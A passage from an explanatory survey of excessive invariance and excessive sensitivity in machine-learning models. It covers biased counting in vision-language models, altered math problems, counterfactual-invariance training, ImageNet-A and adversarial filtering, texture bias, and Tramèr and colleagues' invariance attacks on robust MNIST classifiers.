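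The smaller SigLIP model has a positive rate below 0.5. Simple rephrasing changes its score by 0.055 on average, so flips that make a caption wrong probably change it too, without reliably lowering it. A positive rate near 0.5 shows that a score does not track the meaning of the edit, but a tester would need the size of each change to tell whether the score barely changed or changed in the wrong direction.

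The SigLIP results are puzzling because these models are good at classifying pictures without extra training, which also requires preferring "dog" to "cat" for a picture of a dog. Lee suggests that the training loss is responsible. CLIP learns by ranking the captions in a batch against each other, while SigLIP scores each picture-caption pair separately. But the models also differ in training data and other details, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

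Even the better models handle some kinds of caption change worse than others. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores the original caption above the flipped one 95.5% of the time when the object changes, 82.7% when the colour changes and only 66.5% when the number changes. EVA02-CLIP's invariance error rises from 0.004 for simple added phrases to 0.009 for paraphrases that change the grammar or vocabulary.

### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

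Vision-language models that answer questions can also fail at counting, especially with things whose usual count they have learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with VLMBias, a set of 1,392 pictures. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards and other familiar things. They reviewed the generated pictures by hand and rejected poor or debatable ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

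Five leading models of the time correctly answered every question about a sample of the original pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%.

| Subject | Average accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% |
| Game boards (rows and columns) | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
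| Optical illusions (yes/no, original and altered) | 50.87% |

Low accuracy could simply mean that the models count badly, so Vo and colleagues also measured the *bias rate*, the share of answers that match what is usually true, such as three stripes for Adidas. They found a bias rate of 75.70%. In these cases the human label had changed but the model's output had not, so the bias rate is a fairly direct measure of excessive invariance. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes are easy to miss at a glance.

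Newer models do much better on the whole test. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page lists 2026 scores for its own models and several competitors. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Model | VLMBias accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (best of the original five) | 20.25% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.3% | Lan and colleagues |
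| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro High | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed |

Test settings may explain small differences between rows, but the overall improvement is too large for that. The improvement has also been uneven. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got only 4.6% of the altered animals right and gave the usual number of legs 94.1% of the time.

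The pictures have been public since May 2025, so developers may have trained newer models on them or on similar ones. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) provides a check with new pictures. It reports that GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original pictures but only 15.1% of altered ones, and that 84.5% of its answers on the altered pictures followed habit. In the industrial part of the same test, however, GPT-5 did better on altered pictures (85.1%) than on originals (72.6%).

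Lan and colleagues generated 600 new pictures, including chairs with five legs and furry mugs. Six models from 2026 averaged 22.6%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 31.3%. The models would score higher on a random sample of altered pictures, because an automatic filter kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong, and two of the four parts give credit only if the model answers four related questions correctly. Another part asks about things that the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, to test whether a model will admit that it can't tell. Accuracy was 14% to 26% on the part closest to VLMBias, which asks models to count components. The other five models had no role in the filtering, so their low scores suggest that different models share many of these weaknesses.

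### Altered mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to mathematics in *MATH-Perturb*. They made two kinds of small edits to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The original method of solution still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one. A hard edit might, for example, change one term in an equation and remove the symmetry that made a short solution possible.

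Accuracy fell by 16.49 percentage points for o1-mini on the hard versions and by 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the drop may be because the new problems are harder. But the researchers also found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked, which is excessive invariance in the choice of method. Both models date from around the start of 2025, and models have improved so much at mathematics since then that these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

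### Seeing a change and reporting it

When a model counts two legs on a three-legged bird, its vision component may have missed the third leg, or the model may have given the usual answer despite detecting it. Vo and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. A simple classifier they trained on the vision components' numerical outputs identified the leg count with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background from the pictures also raised the models' average accuracy on the full test from 17.05% to 38.14%, perhaps because the background helps a model recognise the subject and recall the usual answer.

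Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put worked examples in the prompt. For instance, a question about a three-legged peacock might follow pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct count. The researchers mixed ordinary and altered pictures where possible and balanced the answers, so a model could not score better by always giving an unusual number. A few examples should not help much if the model can't count legs, but they should help mainly on altered pictures if expectations from training are overriding the visual evidence.

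The tests covered counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less, and the 8B version got worse at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures.

In the counting task, the fix for one failure raised the 235B model's score on altered animals by 29.4 points but lowered its score on ordinary ones by 6.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to weak counting ability. A model that can't count reliably can still get ordinary animals right by answering from habit, but it makes mistakes when it relies on its own count instead.

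Vo and colleagues had earlier found that examples of altered animals did not help, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different sets of examples, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Training can also make a model more sensitive to small edits. In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when it scored a picture with one altered detail as fitting the original caption almost as well as the original picture did. On ARO, a test of attributes and relations, Qwen-VL 7B scored 93.2% with this method and 86.75% with ordinary fine-tuning.

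### Training a model to ignore a detail only where it is irrelevant

Some details should change the answer to one request but not to another. A request for cooking instructions should get the same answer whatever the user's race, but a request for notable female filmmakers should get different names from a request for male ones. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to make this distinction. They call the desired property *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the answer does not depend on details irrelevant to the request.

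Researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). A language model labelled the pairs using a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | give the same advice in the same tone | cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | use the demographic detail | notable filmmakers |
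| Agnostic | 466 | either is acceptable | advice before a blind date |

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, then used policy-gradient training with a Skywork reward model. This improved the answers overall but also made the answers to invariant pairs differ more.

The reward model was part of the cause. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt. Answers originally written for the white version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the black version. Answers written for the black version also scored higher under the white version, but only by 0.153. If $c$ is a constant preference for the white prompt and $b$ is a bonus for answers scored under the prompt they were written for, then

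$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153$$

so $c$ is about 0.24 and $b$ about 0.09. The constant has no effect on training, because it raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally and the training step subtracts the average. The bonus remains, and it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group. The bonus for gender was larger, at about 0.15.

Their most successful remedy compares two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the female and male versions, and let $y$ and $y'$ be the model's answers to them. A rule-based program $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he". Training then reduces

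$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers. The first term takes the answers written for a man, rewrites them to refer to a woman, and checks whether they score as well as the answers written for a woman. Any constant preference for one prompt cancels out. Two answers can also use different words without a penalty, as long as they are equally good.

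A simpler remedy pushed the model to predict the same next word under both prompts. The model then did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but poorly on open questions. When asked about the role of a change management executive, it gave general advice for a man but made gender inclusion a main part of the job for a woman.

Three language models judged the open answers on substance, assumed ability, tone and unnecessary comments about race or gender. Ordinary training scored lowest on all four criteria, and the method that compares answers under the same prompt had the best overall score. Even with that method, the answers were less even than before the policy-gradient training.

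Demir and colleagues ran a second experiment to check for excessive invariance. It included dependent pairs and applied the remedy only to invariant ones. With the remedy, the judges' scores for answers to dependent pairs stayed close to the starting model's, while ordinary training lowered them. The model also used relevant demographic details as much as it did after ordinary training.

Two results were less encouraging. On multiple-choice questions that call for treating the groups differently, the model gave fewer correct answers than after ordinary training, which may indicate some excessive invariance. On DiscrimEval, a test of yes/no decisions about people, the difference between groups grew as large as it did under ordinary training. The judges' scores for open answers are also noisy, since agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

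## Diagnosing mistakes on natural images and texts

The tests in the previous sections compare inputs that a tester chose or made. In ordinary use, a classifier may get a photograph wrong when there is no second version to compare it with. *Natural adversarial data* consists of unedited inputs that researchers collect because models get them wrong.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a widely used collection called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to excuse confusing, such as Persian cat and candle, and then worked in four steps:

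1. Download photographs that users had labelled on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
4. Pick out clear photographs of a single class by hand.

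Step 2 is *adversarial filtering*, which keeps only the examples that a chosen model fails on. For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. Filtering reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The team picked 80 of those. The full collection has 7,500 photographs.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures that ResNet-50 confidently placed in one of its classes, although they show things that belong to none of them. Their correct label is the garbage class, ⊥, and they test whether a model's confidence drops on unfamiliar things. ResNet-50's confidence did no better than random guessing, scoring 16.2% against 16.67%. Detection has since improved, and according to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best detector fails to flag 18.0% of ImageNet-O when it is set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures.

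Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures in the 200 ImageNet-A classes correctly. Their early scores on ImageNet-A were close to zero, but the best models now exceed 90%. The later figures below come from *DINOv2* (2023) and *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
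| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 63.8% | *DINOv2* |
| MoE-ViE-B | 68.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SigLIP2-g | 90.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PE-core G | 92.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MoE-ViE-H | 93.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, so the largest models now match people on this test. The first three models in the table learned only from ImageNet, while the MoE-ViE models learned from 3.5 billion captioned pictures. Size also matters. With the same training data, a small model scored 27.8% and a larger one, which also divides pictures into finer patches, scored 72.4%.

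Some of the improvement may come from models having trained on similar pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) warned in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that training pictures from the internet may come from the same sources as the ImageNet-A photographs.

### What filtering does to the sample

A score on filtered data does not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the filter removes the easy examples. It removed almost nine in ten dragonfly photographs. The filter also skews comparisons between models. A standard pre-trained ResNet-50 scores exactly 0% on ImageNet-A because the filter removed every image that model classified correctly, while a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scores 2.17%.

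That difference is small, but filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that no language model rose in the rankings when the filter used that same pre-trained model. With the hardest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two of the datasets, so a few extra correct answers can change their order. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filter model already has them.

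Filtering also collects labelling errors, since a classifier that correctly rejects a wrong label appears to have made a mistake. Li and colleagues removed 127 of the 7,500 photographs because they showed objects from several classes or because volunteers couldn't find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. Test sets for unfamiliar objects have a similar problem, because some of their pictures belong to a known class. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many detectors work better than researchers had thought once those pictures are removed.

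Even so, natural data shows that serious errors happen when nobody is trying to cause them, which constructed attacks do not show. Photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50 also fooled every other type of classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, including vision transformers, whereas attacks on individual pixels mostly carry over only between similar models. Adversarial training, the main defence against pixel attacks, did not help, and a classifier trained this way had 1.68% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

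### Turning one mistake into a paired test

One ImageNet-A photograph shows a lynx on a wooden bridge. The classifier ResNeXt-50 gave "park bench" a probability of 0.728 and "lynx" 0.0007. Li and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influenced an output, and it highlighted the bridge. They repeated this for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70% of the mistakes, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

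A highlighted bridge suggests a cause, but it doesn't show what the classifier would do with a different background or a different animal. The photograph alone can't settle whether the classifier is too sensitive or too invariant either, because both definitions compare two inputs. A tester has to build the missing one:

1. Ask several people to label the photograph without telling them the classifier's answer.
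2. Cut out the lynx and fill the hole, which gives a separate animal and an empty bridge.
3. Paste the lynx back where it was. If the output is no longer "park bench", the editing itself affects the classifier and the later steps will be hard to interpret.
4. Put the lynx on other backgrounds, such as plain grey, at the same size and position.
5. Put other objects on the bridge, including a real park bench.

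Suppose the classifier outputs "lynx" for the lynx on grey and "park bench" for the bench on the bridge. Both answers are right, so we can use both pictures as reference inputs for the original photograph.

| Reference input | Edit that gives the original photograph | Human label | Classifier's label | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx on grey | put the bridge behind it | lynx, still lynx | lynx, now park bench | excessive sensitivity |
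| Bench on the bridge | replace the bench with the lynx | park bench, now lynx | park bench, still park bench | excessive invariance |

If the tester replaced the lynx with a beagle and the classifier still output "park bench", this would also suggest that the classifier ignores the animal. But the classifier would be wrong on both pictures, so neither could serve as the reference.

As with the 54 cm rod, one mistake can count as both failures, so repeating steps 4 and 5 many times is more informative. The tester can then count how many backgrounds make the classifier fail to recognize the lynx, and how many objects it labels as a park bench when they are on the bridge.

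If changing the background makes no difference, the tester can try another cue. Hendrycks and colleagues found a photograph that a classifier mislabelled as a banana with high confidence but labelled correctly once they altered its colours. Video frames can also serve as reference inputs, without any editing. In frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions jumped between unrelated classes such as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. This is excessive sensitivity if the classifier also labels some frames correctly.

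### Background against object

To estimate how much backgrounds add to the difficulty of ImageNet-A, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph. Cropping to the box raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. But cropping also enlarges the object, and when the researchers kept its size roughly constant, accuracy was 16.94%. They attribute this 16.94-point gain mainly to removing the background and the other 8.23 points to the object's larger size.

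Even 16.94% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of backgrounds. A model that starts at 0% because of filtering can only improve when an edit changes its answers. Simply using larger input images, with some extra training at that size, raised ResNet-50 to 3.91%. Models that weren't used in the filtering provide better evidence, and they also gained from cropping. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.85% to 34.80%, and EfficientNet-B7 from 38.09% to 49.29%, although these figures include the effect of size. All three models still got more than half of the cropped photographs wrong, so backgrounds can't be the only cause.

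Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a more controlled test with ordinary ImageNet pictures. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. They compared random backgrounds from the object's own class with backgrounds from a random class, so that cutting and pasting affected both sets equally. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random-class backgrounds than with the same-class ones.

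The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, which caused far more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made a classifier output the background's class. They then fixed the background and swapped the objects, as in step 5. With the most misleading insect background, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes output "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects.

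In ordinary photographs, backgrounds help more often than they hurt. Xiao and colleagues found that few of the original backgrounds caused a mistake, while about 35% of the pictures needed their background for a correct answer. Training on pictures of objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the originals. A classifier that uses the background is therefore relying on a real pattern, and ImageNet-A has a high share of pictures in which that pattern fails.

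Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects placed against progressively less related backgrounds. They removed the original objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes, and inserted objects from up to 918 classes. They ranked how related two classes are by averaging the classes' similarity inside ten trained classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairings, and it fell for every model. Six representative models also named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

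The decline depends on how relatedness is measured, since rankings based on word meanings gave different curves. Some backgrounds had the opposite effect, more often human environments than nature scenes. CLIP also showed the dependence, so learning from captions does not remove it. CLIP, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are all several years old, so the results may not apply to the encoders that now score above 90% on ImageNet-A.

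Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some of its mistakes, many patches of the picture indicated the right object, but the final answer was still wrong. Re-ranking the answers using this patch-level evidence raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. As with the models that gave a three-legged bird two legs, some of the necessary information was present in the model, but its answer did not reflect it.

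### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used a program that applies the texture of one picture to the shapes in another, and produced 1,280 of these *cue-conflict* images across 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then chose a category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

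The standard measure is *shape bias*, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The source pictures for each cue-conflict image can serve as reference inputs, because the researchers used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. If people call the combined image a cat and a network calls it an elephant, the network is too sensitive to texture when the reference is the cat photograph, and too invariant to shape when the reference is the picture of elephant skin.

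Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the textures of all the ImageNet pictures with those of random paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on the altered pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the standard ResNet-50. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the originals raised accuracy to 76.72%.

When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on repainted pictures, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by only 0.13 points. Reliance on texture is a real weakness, but correcting it this way fixed almost none of these natural mistakes.

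Later work has questioned how well the test separates shape from texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which outlines from the texture picture remain visible, so the "texture" includes some shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture around the object changes a model's score, even though the object's shape stays the same. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders still mostly follow texture on a small-image version of the test, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape.

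### Texts written to fool a model

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples designed to fool a model. The researchers collected these in three rounds and trained a new model after each, so the examples became harder each round. Unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A, these examples are deliberate attacks, though they are written in ordinary language.

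The writers also explained their examples, and Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labeled the development sets by hand with the kinds of inference behind the right answers. These explanations and labels can suggest what to edit, but someone still has to make the edit. Suppose a model is given the invented premise "The museum closed in 1998 and reopened four years later" and the hypothesis "The museum was open at some point in 2000", and it answers "supports" when the right answer is "contradicts".

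A tester could reword the premise as "The museum was closed from 1998 to 2002". If the model now answers "contradicts", the original mistake is a case of excessive sensitivity to wording. The tester could also change 2000 to 2002 in the original hypothesis, making "supports" the right answer. If the model still answers "supports", it has ignored a change of date that matters, which is excessive invariance. Contrast sets apply the same kind of edit to ordinary test examples.

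*NaturalBench* (2024) matches each question with two unedited photographs that require different answers, so a model that ignores the picture must get one of them wrong. The 55 models tested often gave the same answer to both, and even leading models of the time scored far below people, who got above 90%. A repeated answer is evidence of excessive invariance, but two natural photographs differ in many ways, so finding the detail the model missed still takes a controlled edit.

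## How training against small changes makes a classifier ignore real ones

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image the same label as the training image. If people would label some of those nearby images differently, the classifier learns to ignore a real change. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, with the usual measures of distance, no choice of $\varepsilon$ prevents both failures. They tested this on MNIST with a panel of human judges.

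### Distances that disagree with people

A distance measure is *aligned* with human labels if every image that shares a label with $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label:

$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad O(x_1) = O(x) \ \text{and} \ O(x_2) \neq O(x)$$

Counting changed pixels doesn't meet this condition, because changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 slightly left can change far more pixels and leave it a 3. Euclidean distance doesn't meet it either, as the two edits to the tennis ball photograph showed.

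Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest edit that turns $x$ into a recognisable member of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\} \}$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon^*$ is 20 pixels for a certain 3, and that moving the 3 to the left changes 60 pixels.

| Training radius | The 5, at distance 20 | The shifted 3, at distance 60 |
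|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | outside the radius | outside, so the classifier may misread it (excessive sensitivity) |
| 30 pixels | inside, so training teaches the label 3 (excessive invariance) | outside, so the classifier may misread it (excessive sensitivity) |
| 60 pixels | inside, so training teaches the label 3 (excessive invariance) | inside, so training teaches the correct label |

Any radius that covers the shifted 3 also covers the 5. An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could keep one labelled example of each digit and give each new image the label of the closest example. The label would always be right, because each image is closer to the example of its own digit than to the others. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect classifier could define an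 aligned distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between two images with different labels.

The proof concerns a distance that gets every comparison right. A better but imperfect distance could still reduce the number of images on which one of the failures occurs.

### An attack that changes the digit

To test robust classifiers, the researchers needed images that had changed for people but were still within the training radius. Their automated attack does not consult any classifier, so they could show one set of images to the judges and then use it to test many classifiers. For the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, the attack works as follows:

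1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. Make altered copies of those training images by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, slanting them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%.
3. Find the copy closest to the 8, such as a 3 that lies almost on top of it.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
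5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8. One cluster may remove the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, while the others only change the shape slightly.
6. Use a generative model of digits to pick the combination that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful edits changed a mean of 25.9 pixels. The simpler $\ell_\infty$ version moves every pixel towards the matching pixel in the other image, by at most $\varepsilon$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand in a program that enforced the limit.

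Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They all agreed on 98 of the study's 100 unmodified images. The table shows how often the edits met the 70% threshold for a new human label.

| Edit | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, automated | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
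| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A person could therefore turn most digits into other digits without exceeding the 0.4 limit. Researchers had been assuming that a good classifier should never change its answer within that limit.

### Robust classifiers keep the old label

The researchers then tested an undefended classifier and five robust ones on the automated edits that had changed the human label. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the judges' new labels and how accurate it was under ordinary sensitivity attacks of a similar size. The two PGD classifiers were trained adversarially with projected gradient descent, and the other three robust ones use different defences.

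| Classifier | Accuracy, 25-pixel sensitivity attack | Agreement with people, $\ell_0$ edits | Accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ sensitivity attack at 0.4 | Agreement with people, $\ell_\infty$ edits at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| $\ell_0$-Sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
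| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |

Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Among the robust classifiers, however, more resistance did not always go with less agreement. Binary-ABS resisted the 25-pixel attack best, yet three of the others either matched people less often or had no resistance to that attack. Some of the classifiers were not designed for this type of edit, and the agreement figures come from only about 55 and 37 images.

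A more controlled experiment used one architecture and varied only the training radius, from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the classifiers resisted sensitivity attacks better but agreed with people less often about the edited digits. Even a classifier trained with a radius below 0.1 was more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one.

Unlike the protection, the excessive invariance extended beyond the training radius. A classifier trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above, it agreed with people less than the undefended classifier did. The argument about $\varepsilon^*$ only explains errors within the radius, so it does not account for this. Choosing a cautious radius may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

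Robustness and invariance can be the same property. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) describe a simple defence that turns every pixel with a brightness below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before classifying the image. Most small changes in brightness then have no effect. But if somebody turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4, the defence erases the strokes and the classifier receives the same image as before.

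### A guarantee for the wrong label

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, or *certificate*. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. This means they could prove that, for at least 87% of test images, no edit within that limit would change the classifier's output from the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 automated edits at 0.4, including those that had not changed the human label. It gave the original label for 96% of them and the judges' label for only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it gave the judges' label for 12%.

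We would expect these scores from a classifier that never responded to the edits, because people kept the original label for 63% of the images edited automatically and 12% of those edited by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the label of the unedited image, which is wrong once the digit has changed.

### Overly robust features

These classifiers can ignore real differences between digits and still do well on ordinary test images, partly because MNIST contains only tidy digits, which its creators centred and straightened. A classifier can fit such data with a large radius as long as no two training images of different digits are too close together. Even unlimited digits prepared this way might not include the in-between images that the attack finds.

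The classifier must also have learned something that predicts the label in new test images and survives large edits. Tramèr and colleagues call this an *overly robust feature*, and show how one can arise in an artificial task with two classes, $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. Each input has $d + 2$ features:

- $x_1$ is always $z/2$. The human label is the sign of $x_1$, so this feature alone defines the concept.
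- $x_2$ equals $z$ with probability $(1 + 1/k)/2$, and $-z$ otherwise.
- The other $d$ features are noisy numbers with an average of $z/\sqrt{d}$.

The constant $k$ controls how reliable the other features are. In the real world, $k$ might be 100, so $x_2$ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who collect a dataset tend to remove odd cases, which makes accidental patterns more reliable. The researchers model this by setting $k$ to $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $x_2$ matches the class about 95% of the time. They also assume that a few labels are wrong, so that even the most accurate classifier uses more than $x_1$.

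That classifier combines all the features and usually agrees with people, but it is excessively sensitive. With $d = 10{,}000$, each noisy feature averages only 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can change the output by shifting all of them by a small multiple of 0.01, because the shifts add up. The human label stays the same because $x_1$ has barely moved.

A second classifier uses only $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is either 1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier keeps its accuracy of about 95% under any attack of size 0.99, which is an excellent result on a standard robustness test. But $x_1$ is only 0.5 or −0.5, so the same attacker can reverse the human label by moving $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.49, and can in this way make the classifier disagree with people on every input.

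In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like $x_2$. It probably isn't much help in recognizing an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good clue in MNIST. It is also hard to change, because changing a black pixel by 0.4 can't make it bright.

### Partial help from data augmentation

In the artificial task, a developer who knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant can force the classifier to rely on $x_1$ by randomising $x_2$ during training, a technique called *data augmentation*. Tramèr and colleagues tried augmentation on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting each digit before applying the usual attack. Classifiers trained this way agreed with people about edited digits more often than classifiers trained without augmentation, and high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach.

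The second effect is desirable, since a classifier should not score well on images whose labels no longer fit. But the classifiers trained at large radii still agreed with people less than an undefended classifier did. Augmentation also requires a developer to know in advance which features don't matter.

### The opposite result inside the network

Earlier work seemed to show that adversarial training reduces excessive invariance. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer, which the final layer uses to choose a label. They took two photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its numbers nearly matched those of the second.

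With an ordinary ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph still looked like the first one, so two very different pictures had almost the same internal representation. With an adversarially trained, or robust, ResNet-50, it came to resemble the second. The robust network gave the same result when the search started from random noise, and for objects from classes it had never trained on. When the researchers limited how much the pixels could change, they could still closely match the ordinary network's representation, but not the robust network's.

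Tramèr and colleagues reply that their result is about the final label and edits of limited size, while Engstrom and colleagues examined an internal layer and mostly allowed edits of any size. A network can represent a 3 and an edited 3 quite differently and still give both the same label, because many representations lead to each label. Robustness to large edits under a misaligned distance makes the final labels too invariant, but doesn't necessarily make earlier layers too invariant.

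The effect of adversarial training also depends on the training radius. Engstrom and colleagues trained on photographs with a small radius, within which most edits preserve the human label. The recognisable metamers that Feather and colleagues obtained from adversarially trained networks also fit this pattern. Adversarial training can therefore remove some of an ordinary network's excessive invariance, but it can add a different kind when the radius is too large.

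### Training on edited digits

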